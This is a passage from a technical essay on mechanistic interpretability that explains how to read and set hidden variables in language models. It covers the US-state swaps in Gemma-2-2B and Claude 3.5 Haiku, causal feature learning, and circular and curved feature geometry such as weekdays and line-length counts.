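and the cell map returns the state with the largest share if that share is at least 0.5, and "none" otherwise.

| Prompt | Texas total (share) | California total (share) | Oklahoma total (share) | Reading by total | Reading by share |
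|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 12 (1.00) | 1 (0.10) | 1 (0.25) | Texas | Texas |
| Tulsa | 5 (0.42) | 0 (0.00) | 4 (1.00) | Texas | Oklahoma |
| A recipe | 1 (0.08) | 1 (0.10) | 0 (0.00) | none | none |

The correction will produce more false readings for weak groups, because a smaller stray activation is enough to raise their share. An activation of 2 brings Oklahoma to a share of 0.5, compared with 6 for Texas.

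To set the state to California on the Dallas prompt, the experimenter sets the Texas features to zero and the California features to their typical activations. If the Texas features are at 7, 4 and 1, they change by −7, −4 and −1. If the two California features are at 0 and 1 and their typical activation is 5, they change by +5 and +4. The experimenter adds these changes along the features' decoder directions. The experimenter should also set the leftover Oklahoma activation of 1 to zero, since State is supposed to have one value and the intervention should set the whole cell. The cell map then gives shares of 0, 1 and 0.

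A quick check on the setting rule is to set the state to the value it already has. On the Dallas prompt, this replaces 7, 4 and 1 with 6, 4 and 2. Under the causal model, the answer should not change. If it changes, the rule is disturbing something other than the state, and the results of swapping in a different state are hard to interpret.

### Prompts with two states or none

Consider the prompt "Unlike Oakland, Dallas lies in a state whose capital is". Suppose the group totals for Texas, California and Oklahoma are 0, 10 and 0 at the token "Oakland", and 12, 1 and 1 at "Dallas". Adding them over the whole prompt gives 12, 11 and 1, or shares of 1.00, 1.10 and 0.25. The cell map returns California, although the question is about Texas.

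The solution is to tie each variable to a token position. The causal model for this prompt needs two variables, the state of the first city and the state of the second. Their cells contain the same seven features at different positions, so the cells don't overlap. Setting only the second variable to Oklahoma should produce "Oklahoma City" and leave the model's representation of Oakland unchanged. Since prompts differ in length, the experimenter has to define the position by its role, for example "the last token of the city that the question is about". The model may also have copied the state to a later token, such as the final "is", so the cell would have to include the state features there too, or the old value will remain after the intervention.

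Whether an intervention works can depend on the token where it is made. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on a couplet that Claude 3.5 Haiku ends with "rabbit". They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green", at one token at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break before the second line, where the model seems to plan its rhyme.

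A cell map always returns a single value, so its output is not evidence that the network represents only one. The map assigns Texas to a pattern with a Texas share of 1.0 and a California share of 0.9, just as it would if the California share were zero. To test exclusivity, one can count how often the second-largest share also passes the threshold at the chosen position. If this happens often, the position may be too coarse, or the network may really hold two states there at once, in which case State is not a variable in the required sense.

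The causal model must also specify what Capital returns when State is "none". An unspecified capital would be more accurate than "none", because a model that has lost its state apparently still names some capital. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features, which weakens the representation of Texas, Claude 3.5 Haiku named other state capitals. It stopped naming capitals when they inhibited the features for saying a capital.

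### Many patterns for one value

The fibre of a value is the set of all patterns that a map sends to that value. In the example, the fibre of Texas contains the activations (7, 4, 1) and (6, 4, 2), but also (12, 0, 0) and (120, 80, 40), as long as the other groups are inactive. The setting rule has to pick one pattern from the fibre.

Setting each feature to its average activation is a reasonable default, but the averages can form a pattern that no prompt produces. If one Texas feature fires at 12 on half of the prompts and another fires at 12 on the other half, the average is 6 for each. Copying the activations from a single source prompt avoids this problem, but it also copies whatever else those features encode about that prompt.

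When Birardi and Paulo tried to change Indiana to Arkansas in Gemma-2-2B, amplifying the target features by a factor of 5 produced "Little Rock", but a factor of 20 produced a meaningless token. A cell map that picks the largest share would assign both patterns to Arkansas. Because the two patterns lead to different outputs, the fibre for Arkansas is too wide, and the experimenter should treat only a limited range of activations as valid settings. Factors of 50, 100 and 200 fixed none of 80 swaps that had narrowly failed.

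A pattern can also contain too few features. In an experiment on companies and their founders, Birardi and Paulo amplified only the 1, 3, 5 or 10 most influential of the 67 features in their set for Facebook. None of these smaller sets redirected the model to Mark Zuckerberg at any multiplier, although the full set did for some sources. A cell map might well read "Facebook" from a handful of those features, so setting a value may take more features than reading it.

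### Swapping Texas for California

In the best-known swap, Lindsey and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features, and activated the California features they had found on the Oakland prompt. Its output was "Sacramento", as the causal model predicts. The researchers had settled the feature groups before measuring any effects, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the result.

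"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" silences a group of features more harshly than the worked example does. It clamps them to a negative multiple of their original activations, and no input can produce negative activations. This may help counteract Claude 3.5 Haiku's additional shortcut from Dallas to Austin when the Texas features are made negative. But it makes the experiment a less direct test of what the model does when the state is California.

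Lindsey and colleagues also injected values that are not US states. These swaps worked too, but some needed larger injections than swaps between states. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the mechanisms active on the Dallas prompt. If so, the variable may be broader than "the state", perhaps "the region whose capital is wanted", with US states as its usual values in this context. Alternatively, the injected features may have weaker effects in every context. Starting from a prompt about a city in a foreign country would help separate the two explanations. If context matters, another country should be easier to inject there than a US state.

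### Fifty states

To test how often the method works beyond a few successful examples, Birardi and Paulo ran swaps between all fifty states in Gemma-2-2B, using one city per state, which gives 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs. Their program provided feature groups for the city, state and capital. For each pair, they added to the model's activations −2 times each source feature's recorded contribution and 20 times each target feature's. They let the attention patterns change in response.

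In 72.8% of the pairs, the model's output switched to the target's capital. With random control features, matched in number and distribution over layers and drawn from outside all the relevant groups, it switched in 0.7% of the pairs. With control features chosen for their high influence on the output, up to the same total influence as the labelled features, it switched in 4.2%.

The 72.8% success rate includes every pair for which any attempt worked. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried all seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups and, if these failed, searched for a better multiplier. With all three groups and the standard multiplier of 20, the rate was 31.4%. Choosing the best of the seven combinations for each pair raised it to 69.8%, and the multiplier search raised it to 72.8%.

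The controls received the same search for a multiplier but had no labelled groups to choose among. The random control had three draws per pair, and the high-influence control had one set. In an earlier version of a related experiment, with Texas as the target, Birardi and Paulo let sets of 21, 100 and 200 high-influence features inherit the labels and picked the best combination each time. These sets succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the source states, but for only 6%, 12% and 2% when each set had to be used whole. Birardi and Paulo discarded this version because the success came from the labels. That is a fair reason, and it supports the view that the labels mark useful divisions, but it also means that the gap between 72.8% and 4.2% partly reflects the freedom to choose a combination after seeing the result.

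A fairer comparison uses the same combination for all pairs. The best combination, state plus capital, succeeded in 43.6% of pairs at the standard multiplier, still about ten times the rate of the high-influence features. I therefore see no reason to doubt that the groups contain specific information about the states.

The success of picking a combination for each pair may not be pure luck, because the same combination often worked for a given target state with many different sources. An experimenter could choose the combination for each target on half of the sources and test it on the other half. This would replace the search over combinations for each pair with a rule, fixed in advance, for setting the variable.

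Birardi and Paulo scored generously, counting a success if the output contained the full name of the target capital or any distinctive word of it, or if the first token was part of that name. Read literally, this would accept "Oklahoma" for "Oklahoma City". They also report a stricter classification based on the first generated token, which requires the target capital's score to rise, the source capital's to fall, and the target's to end up higher than the source's. With the best combination, 34.9% of the pairs met this standard, against 15.3% for random features. Random features succeeded in 4.6% of single attempts at the standard multiplier but in only 0.7% of pairs after the search, which is puzzling because the best of several attempts shouldn't be worse than an average one. Both figures are far below those of the labelled groups.

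Removing the old answer proves little. At the standard settings, the labelled groups suppressed the source capital in 92.8% of the pairs, and random features did so in 83.4%. Almost any large disturbance stops the model from outputting "Austin", but getting it to output "Sacramento" requires features that carry information about California.

### The state group alone

Most of these combinations change more than the variable State. If an experimenter writes the features for Sacramento along with those for California, the model may answer "Sacramento" without computing it from the state. Only the state group on its own tests whether the later step uses State as the causal model claims. The appendix of Birardi and Paulo gives the rates for each combination at the fixed multiplier of 20:

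| Groups changed | Successful swaps | Median rank of the target capital |
|---|---|---|
| City | 8.3% | 190 |
| State | 24.1% | 14 |
| Capital | 19.8% | 11 |
| State + capital | 43.6% | 3 |
| State + city | 15.8% | 28 |
| Capital + city | 15.9% | 30 |
| All three | 31.5% | 5 |

The evidence that State can be set as a variable is a success rate of 24.1%, about a third of the headline figure. This is probably an underestimate, because the multiplier of 20 is often too large. When Birardi and Paulo searched for multipliers, most successes clustered around 2.4 and 6.9. They do not report the success rate of this search for the state group alone.

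Some failures may also have little to do with State. Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska rarely worked as targets, and Birardi and Paulo point out that the model often doesn't give their capitals as its top answer even without an intervention. If the model doesn't give the right capital for Vermont, setting State to Vermont correctly won't produce "Montpelier". A swap from Vermont to Kansas produced "Kansas is Hutchinson", which is a city in Kansas but not the capital. Birardi and Paulo attribute this to a Kansas group that represents Kansas cities in general and not Topeka. But a group for the value Kansas shouldn't represent Topeka in particular, so the swap may have set State correctly and failed at the later step from state to capital.

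The city results are harder to reconcile with the causal model, because the city groups don't behave like settings of the variable City at this strength. In the chain from City to State to Capital, setting the city to Oakland should be enough to produce "Sacramento", yet setting the city group alone succeeded in only 8.3% of the pairs. Adding the city group to the other two should make no difference, since all three settings agree, but it lowered the success rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo explain that city features encode the model's input, not the output it should produce. Strongly amplified city features may also disrupt the output directly. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida with all three groups, the first token was "Beach".

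### Human groups and other questions

Only the Dallas graph had a public grouping made by a person, so Birardi and Paulo compared human and automatic groups with Texas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. The automatic groups redirected the model to Austin for 40 sources and the human groups for 38. With their labels shuffled, the same human-selected features redirected it for none. Both methods used the search over combinations and suppressed the source state with the automatic groups, so the comparison covers only the features that write the new value.

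The human groups amplified 4 features per attempt on average, while the automatic groups amplified 96.5. Four well-chosen features were therefore nearly as good for writing Texas as a hundred. The human groups also worked at a lower median multiplier (2.0 against 4.1), which keeps the activations closer to those of real prompts. These results may not generalise, because Texas is a single value and the Facebook experiment suggested the opposite.

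Birardi and Paulo repeated the full experiment with three other kinds of question. Each has an intermediate step like the state: the book a character appears in, the company that makes a product, and the painter of a painting.

| Answer wanted | Pairs | Best combination after search | Random features | High-influence features | Intermediate group alone, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
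| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 63.3% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| First name of a painting's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

(A second table in the paper gives 50.0% instead of 41.7% for founders. The high-influence figure for painters covers only 56 of the 90 pairs.)

Books provide the best case for an intermediate variable. Setting only the book redirected the model to the right author in 63.3% of the pairs, with no search and no author features, although the test included only ten characters. The company groups were much less successful, perhaps because the features labelled as the company also represented the product. In one failed swap, Birardi and Paulo replaced Windows with Oculus using only the company group, and the model's most likely continuation became "Rift", the name of an Oculus product.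 For paintings, the groups for the painter and the first name overlap because "Claude" is part of "Claude Monet", so the two variables don't have separate cells.

Birardi and Paulo's results support the claim that the groups carry specific information about the values, and that setting these groups can often redirect the model's answer. They do not claim to have fully identified the model's hidden variables.

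### When two patterns count as one value

So far, the list of values has come from a map of the United States. The network may divide its activations differently, so the experimenter needs a criterion for merging and separating values. Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, provide one as part of an approach called causal feature learning: low-level states with the same effects under manipulation belong to the same value. Patterns a and b are one value if

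P(y | do(a)) = P(y | do(b)) for every outcome y

where do(a) means that the experimenter writes pattern a into the system, whatever the input was.

For example, the patterns recorded on prompts about Dallas and Houston count as one value if writing either one into the model gives "Austin", and every other answer, the same probability. The patterns for Georgia the US state and Georgia the country need to be separate values, even if they share most of their features, because one should lead to "Atlanta" and the other to "Tbilisi". The grouping depends on which outcomes are considered. If every prompt asked which country a city is in, Texas and California would have the same effect and merge into one value. To show that the variable has a separate value for each of the fifty states, an experimenter needs questions whose answers distinguish all fifty.

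The criterion also applies to "none". With a threshold of 0.5, Texas shares of 0.1 and 0.4 get the same value, but a share of 0.4 may still push the model noticeably towards "Austin". A better threshold would be the point where the Texas features start to have an effect, which the experimenter can find by writing them at increasing strength. Birardi and Paulo found that swaps began to work at different strengths for different pairs, so there may be no single threshold for all states.

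Observation alone can suggest too many values. *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, a 2014 paper on finding causes in images, treats the difference between observing and manipulating as key to causal analysis. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) defines the observational version of the criterion, under which two patterns are equivalent if P(y | a) = P(y | b) for every outcome y. For example, one Texas pattern might occur mostly in sports articles and another mostly in history books, so observation would separate them because different words follow each. But if the difference comes from the topic, which the network represents elsewhere, writing either pattern into the same prompt will have the same effect, and the two are one value of State.

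Chalupka and colleagues prove that, in general, the causal division only merges observational classes and doesn't split them, so an experimenter needs to test only one pattern from each class. If 1,000 recorded patterns fall into 60 observational classes, that means 60 tests instead of 1,000. This applies only to patterns that actually occur, so it doesn't cover features clamped to negative values or amplified twentyfold.

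In a real network, no two patterns will have exactly the same effects, so patterns have to be merged when their effects differ by less than some tolerance. But pattern a may be close enough to b, and b to c, while a and c are too far apart to merge. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* assumes a finite number of discrete values, so a clustering algorithm can set the boundaries between them. This works for states, but it would impose arbitrary cuts on a concept that varies continuously.

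Arora and colleagues' clustering method also compares neurons' effects on the output, but it requires the neurons to respond to similar inputs too. The causal criterion depends only on the effect of writing a pattern into the model, not on where the pattern came from.

### Finding the variables without a hypothesis

All of these procedures start with a researcher's guess about which variable the network represents. It is natural to guess that a network represents the state when it answers questions about state capitals, but a researcher may have no such guess for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level variables and their cell maps directly from low-level measurements in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*.

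They assume that every influence of one low-level variable on another passes through one of a small number of hidden factors. Let A be a matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if variable i influences variable j, and a 0 otherwise. The assumption is that

A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

where Q records which variables feed each factor and R records which variables each factor feeds. The product ◇ gives a 1 if at least one factor connects the two variables. A factor's value is a function of the variables that feed it, and this function serves as its cell map. Saulus and colleagues prove that the factors of such a system form a causal abstraction of it.

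Their proof also translates interventions on part of a cell, such as a change to a single Texas feature, which have no obvious counterpart in the three-variable model. In the framework of Saulus and colleagues, fixing one low-level variable changes the mechanism of the factors it feeds and leaves their other inputs free. If an experimenter fixes one Texas feature at 10, State still depends on the city through the remaining features, but the function that determines State now has a constant in place of one input. The high-level model can describe this intervention, although it is not equivalent to "set State to Texas".

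Several factorisations can produce the same matrix A, so Saulus and colleagues add the anchor assumption. Each factor must have at least one input variable that feeds only that factor, and at least one output variable that only that factor feeds. Suppose feature 1 feeds State, feature 2 feeds Language and feature 3 feeds both. The rows of features 1 and 2 in A then each contain the pattern of a single factor, while the row of feature 3 combines the two. With anchors for every factor, the factorisation is unique except for the order of the factors. This requirement is weaker than disjoint cells, where every feature would have to be an anchor, and it allows features that represent more than one concept.

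Saulus and colleagues show that relabelling a factor's values in any one-to-one way, and adjusting the mechanisms to match, leaves all low-level behaviour unchanged. A researcher may therefore learn from the data that a variable has fifty values, but needs descriptions or known prompts to learn that value 17 is Texas.

In simulations where at least part of the mechanisms was linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Saulus and colleagues then trained five small networks to classify whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and applied the method, with three factors, to their 96 neurons. They expected to find divisibility by 2, by 3 and by 6. On a measure that also captures non-linear dependence, the factors scored 0.72 for the expected concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by an unrelated prime. Divisibility by 2 was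 the clearest, correlating at 0.80 with one factor. Divisibility by 3 was much weaker, perhaps because the networks use another strategy that works for numbers in this range.

The experiment is much smaller in scale than a dictionary with millions of features and a variable with fifty values. The user has to supply the number of factors, and Saulus and colleagues have not yet studied what happens when that number is wrong. They also have not tested whether setting a learned factor changes a network's answer as the high-level model predicts.

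## Lists, circles and curves as the shape of a variable

The cell map and the setting rule for State treat its values as an unordered list with no intermediate values. Other variables have more structure. The days of the week repeat in a fixed order, and the number of characters in a line of text can take many values, each only slightly different from its neighbours. Language models seem to represent the days as a circle and the character count as a curve. The shape affects which features an experimenter should group, how to read the variable's value from them, and what it means to set that value.

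### Lists as corners

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) describes the geometry of a list. It treats a concept as a variable that is influenced by the context and influences the output. The theory covers only the last step of a language model, where the model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation vector by a vector for that token. Each value w of a concept has a set of tokens, which for "mammal" includes "dog" and "Tiger". A vector ℓ(w) represents the value if adding it to the activation raises the probability of these tokens without affecting unrelated concepts, such as the language of the output, or changing the relative odds of tokens within the set. A vector that also favored "dog" over "Tiger" would represent a blend of "mammal" and "dog".

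Park and colleagues prove that such a vector has a natural length as well as a direction. After a change of coordinates and with a suitable origin, its product with the vector g(y) of a token y is

ℓ(w)·g(y) = b(w) if y is a token for w, and 0 otherwise

where b(w) is a positive constant. With the lengths fixed, each value is a point, and the concept is the polytope that has these points as its corners. Three values form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. On their poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs* (2024), they give a condition under which k values take up k − 1 dimensions. Roughly, there must be activations that give the values any probabilities one likes. Under that condition, the fifty US states would need 49 dimensions.

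The theory also predicts that the difference between two values is orthogonal to the vector of the category they share. The decoder directions in the earlier example happen to have this property. If Texas is (3, 1, 0) and California is (3, −1, 0), their common part, "a US state", is (3, 0, 0). Replacing Texas with California adds (0, −2, 0), which is orthogonal to the common part, so the swap changes which state is represented but leaves the "US state" component unchanged.

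Park and colleagues report the predicted geometry for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3, two families of open models. They took the concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. Their result may not reveal much about the models, however. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with categories made of random objects and found similar polytopes and right angles. It also found them with random, untrained token vectors.

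The critique blames the change of coordinates, which makes the token vectors as orthogonal to one another as possible. Suppose a, b and c are orthogonal vectors of length 1 for three unrelated tokens, and their average m represents an invented category that contains all three. Then m·a = 1/3 and m·m = 1/3, so m·(a − m) = 0. The meaningless category is orthogonal to the difference between its member and itself, just as the theory predicts for "animal" and "mammal". (The critique uses the sum of the three vectors instead of the average. With the sum this particular relation fails, but the argument survives the correction.)

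One of the original researchers replied under an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language*. When the team split the data used to estimate the vectors, real categories still produced right angles, but shuffled ones no longer did. This is a reasonable defence of the orthogonality result. The researcher claims only that the polytopes follow from defining vectors with a length. A polytope is therefore a useful picture of a list, but finding one is weak evidence that a network uses that list.

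*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews some evidence for corners from other work. In that research, the categories of image classifiers converge at the final layer to the corners of a simplex, the polytope in which k corners span k − 1 dimensions. Later studies derive a similar structure for next-token prediction. But these results concern the output end of a network, while State on the Dallas prompt is an intermediate step.

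### Why a circle cannot be taken apart

A list of fifty states may fill 49 dimensions, but one can still study it one state at a time. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when this is impossible. They use "feature" for any function that maps some of the inputs to vectors, whether or not a dictionary has a unit for it. Such a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet at least one of two conditions:

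- The feature is separable if a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The feature is a mixture if a and b are never active together. On a share w of the inputs b is zero and only a varies, and the remaining inputs form a separate distribution. Their example is a list of dog breeds.

A feature that meets neither condition under any rotation and shift is an irreducible multidimensional feature.

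The dog breeds are a one-hot list, in which each value has its own coordinate. With three states, Texas would be (1, 0, 0), California (0, 1, 0) and Oklahoma (0, 0, 1). Let a be the first coordinate and b the other two. The feature is a mixture because b is zero for Texas and a is zero for the other states. Splitting b in the same way separates California from Oklahoma, so a dictionary can reasonably give each state its own features.

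If the seven days of the week are spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78), with both coordinates active. Rotating the axes can bring another day onto an axis, but most days will still need both coordinates. The coordinates are also not independent, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. In a one-hot list, all pairs of values are equally far apart, whereas on this circle Monday is 0.87 from Tuesday and 1.95 from Thursday.

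Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replace the two conditions with measures of degree. The separability index is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one part reveals about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. A low value means that some rotation makes the parts nearly independent. The mixture index is

M(f) = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

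with the maximum over all directions v and shifts c. It is the largest share of the active inputs that fits into a thin band, where one coordinate is close to zero. For the weekdays they set ε to 0.1.

If the seven days of the week are equally common, a one-hot list has a mixture index of 6/7, or 0.86, because the coordinate for Monday is zero on the other six days. The index for a circle is 2/7, or 0.29, because a straight line meets a circle at no more than two points, and a band this thin catches no more than two of the seven days. An irreducible feature should have a low mixture index and a high separability index.

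### Finding circles in a dictionary

A few features could span the plane of a circle, but the SAE would then have to activate two of them at once for most days, which the sparsity penalty discourages. According to Engels and colleagues, training instead tends to produce many features around the circle, with similar directions for neighbouring points. They use this similarity to recover the circle in three steps.

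They first compute the cosine similarity between every pair of decoder directions, remove the pairs below a threshold, and treat each connected group as a cluster. Two distant values can end up in the same cluster through the values between them. On a perfect circle of weekdays, Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90, but neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, Monday and Thursday are still connected through Tuesday and Wednesday, so all four days stay in one cluster. They also use spectral clustering.

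They then reconstruct the model's activations using only the features in one cluster, ignoring inputs on which none of those features is active. They project the reconstructed points onto pairs of principal components, inspect the projections and compute the two indices.

In the invented example of four features, clustering by direction grouped Texas with California. This made it a poor method there, because the aim was to collect the features for a single value. Here the aim is to join different values of one variable, so the same behaviour is useful. A group of states that share a strong "US state" component might also pass the clustering step, and the mixture index should then identify it as a list.

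Engels and colleagues applied the method to public SAEs for GPT-2 and to SAEs they trained on three layers of Mistral 7B, a larger open model. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, and in Mistral 7B they found circles for the days and months. The circle usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component mostly reflects intensity, which determines the circle's radius, so the complete shape is closer to a cone.

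They ranked 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by the product of the separability index and one minus the mixture index, averaged over up to four planes. The weekday cluster came 9th, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th. They had already picked out these clusters by eye, so the ranking confirms that the indices respond to circles. The ranking is less convincing as an automatic detector, because many clusters with no obvious meaning scored just as well. The ranks also depend on how one combines the indices, and an alternative scheme placed the same three clusters 8th, 105th and 12th.

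The indices apply only to flat projections, which can be misleading because seven equidistant corners of a simplex also look like a heptagon from certain angles. But a simplex has such a view for each of the 360 circular orders of seven days, so the leading components would be unlikely to show the calendar order by chance.

### Setting the day of the week

A circle in the activations may play no part in the model's answers. To test whether it does, Engels and colleagues used two kinds of prompt. One asks for a day, such as the day two days from Monday, and the other asks for a month, such as the month four months from January. Seven days and seven durations give 49 day prompts, and twelve months and twelve durations give 144 month prompts.

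| Model | Correct on weekdays | Correct on months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can hardly do the task, so the shape alone does not imply that a model can calculate with it. The two larger models fail at the same sums in plain notation, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7, so their method for weekdays does not seem to be a general one for modular arithmetic.

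To change the starting day, Engels and colleagues reduce the activations at its token to five principal components and train a linear probe from these to a circle. The target for day α is

circle(α) = (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7)

They then write the point for the new day α′ into the plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In full, the new activation is

x′ = x̄ + WᵀP⁺(circle(α′) − PWx̄)

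where x̄ is the average activation, W projects onto the five components, P is the probe and P⁺ is its pseudoinverse, which converts a point on the circle back into the five components. (The printed formula has x̄ alone in place of PWx̄, which must be shorthand, since only the projected vector has two coordinates.) The setting rule needs only the label of the new day, with no activations from a source prompt.

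Substituting every other day or month in each prompt gave 294 weekday swaps and 1,584 month swaps. In the early layers of both Llama and Mistral, writing the new day's position on the circle into the activation had almost the same effect as replacing the entire activation with the one from a prompt about that day. The effect faded after about layer 15, when the model had copied the day to the last token.

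This is strong evidence that the circle can convey the day of the week by itself. It is weaker evidence that the model normally relies only on the circle, because replacing everything outside the plane with its average removes any other copy of the day that might compete. Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than swapping all five principal components, but the comparison gives the circle an advantage because the five-component swap left the rest of the old activation in place.

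Engels and colleagues also wrote points away from the circle, at 100 angles and at distances from 0 to twice the radius. On Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle, so the patterns that count as Monday (its fibre) would form roughly a wedge. The experimenter can vary the radius somewhat but the angle very little. This is more specific than the rule for State, where no one knows in advance how far a Texas pattern can deviate before the output breaks down.

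These experiments used a probe trained on the task itself. Engels and colleagues repeated them with the plane they found by clustering SAE features from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They measured the score of the original answer minus that of the target, so a more negative number means a more successful swap. At layer 8, the trained probe gave −2.58 and the SAE plane −2.01. When they applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the trained probe gave 0.029 and the SAE plane −2.32.

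The SAE plane works nearly as well as a supervised one and transfers better to a neighbouring layer. Engels and colleagues suggest that it may be closer to what the model represents, but overfitting by the probe would also explain the difference. The method still needs some supervision, because they needed labelled prompts to find where each day lies on the plane.

The days form seven clusters on the circle, but activations can also fall between them. When Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very late on Monday", the activation moved from Monday towards Tuesday, and "very early" moved it towards Sunday. A list of seven values cannot represent these intermediate positions.

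Engels and colleagues point out that their definition is purely statistical and doesn't refer to interventions. This matters for a causal variable because no statistic can separate two properties that always occur together in the text, even if the network could use one without the other. The swaps provide an interventional test for weekdays and months, but most of the high-scoring clusters have had no such test. Engels and colleagues also don't know why they found so few interpretable circles. Other multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, their clustering may miss some, or there may be few to find.

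### The character count as a curve

In text with a fixed line width, a model has to predict where each line ends. This depends on how many characters the line already has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability.

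The dictionary had 10 million features and came from a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that span several layers. Ten of these features represent the character count. Each is active over a range of counts, for example from about 35 to 55 characters or from 45 to 65. The ranges get wider towards the end of long lines, and they overlap, so two features are active for most counts.

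When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear regression on the activations still predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), so a good linear fit does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line. The ten features lie along the curve, and a reconstruction from those features alone follows it closely, apart from slight kinks near the features' own directions.

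Bending the line improves resolution. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable positions would require either very large activations at one end or very small steps. A curve can keep all positions at a similar distance from the origin and still separate neighbours. The curve also folds back on itself to fit into six dimensions, so as two counts get further apart, their similarity drops below zero and then rises again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing.

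The second reason is that curves help the model calculate when a line is almost full. A second curve represents the line width. An attention head (one of the units that move information between tokens) rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count matches a slightly larger width. The head then responds strongly when the line is almost full. If the count and the width had only one dimension each, the same operation would multiply them, and the product would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. Several heads use different offsets, because a single head cannot distinguish, for example, 5 remaining characters from 17.

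Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve in two ways. When they removed the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions became much worse at line breaks and hardly changed elsewhere. They also changed the count on a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and whose next word was "aluminum". For this they used the rule

a′ = a − μ(old) + μ(new)

where a is the activation and μ(n) is the average activation at count n. They applied it to three early layers and the last two tokens, and kept the two counts consistent by setting the earlier token 6 characters lower. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The swaps are on a single prompt, but the removal experiment covers a whole dataset and supports the same conclusion.

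### What cutting the curve loses

A variable with ten values, one per feature and its stretch of the line, would be too coarse for the task. Suppose the line width is 50 and the next word needs 5 characters. At a count of 42 the word fits, and at 48 it doesn't. If both counts fall under the value "40 to 55", the causal model predicts the same output for both and is wrong for one.

The relative shares of neighbouring features encode the position. If two features peak at 45 and 55 characters and have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, simple interpolation gives 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 55 = 47.5. The cell map for State would instead return 45, the peak of the feature with the larger share. Because both features are active, it would also indicate that the variable has two values at once, although the features describe a single position.

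Using 150 values instead of ten avoids this loss, but merging values with similar effects could then chain together all the counts along the line. Probes that Gurnee and colleagues trained to identify the exact count had a typical error of 5 characters, so the model's own estimate appears to be imprecise. Setting the count to 42 will therefore have nearly the same effect as setting it to 43.

A cell map for a curve should therefore return a position. Gurnee and colleagues describe one that projects the activation onto the six dimensions and takes the nearest point on the curve. The length of the projection indicates how confident the model is. The setting rule writes the average for the desired count, and it works for counts at a feature's peak and for counts between the peaks of two features.

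A geometric description requires the researcher to know what the curve measures. Gurnee and colleagues could average the activations by character count only because they knew to count characters. They had first tried probes without an attribution graph and made little progress, because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They learned which quantities to look for from the features. They say that splitting a curve into features imposes a "complexity tax" on the explanation, which a geometric description can reduce when the quantity is known.

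T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, also found SAE features that each peak at some position in the line, but their automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting. A feature that fires between 35 and 55 characters into a line fires on all sorts of words, so grouping features by description would probably fail here, as it did for addition.

### Learning the group during training

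Clustering repairs a dictionary after training has cut a circle into pieces. Block-sparse featurizers avoid the cut by learning small groups of directions from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume that an activation vector is a sum of contributions from a few blocks:

x = z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + … + z_G D_G + noise

Here D_g contains b directions, and z_g contains b coordinates, which may be negative. Most of the G blocks have z_g = 0 on any one input. With b = 1 this is close to an ordinary SAE. The ideal objective is to minimise

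½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

The penalty applies once to each active block, however many of its coordinates are in use. A weekday circle can therefore occupy one two-dimensional block and incur the same penalty as a single unit, so the penalty does not favor splitting it into sparse pieces during training.

Finding the exact minimum is too expensive, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations:

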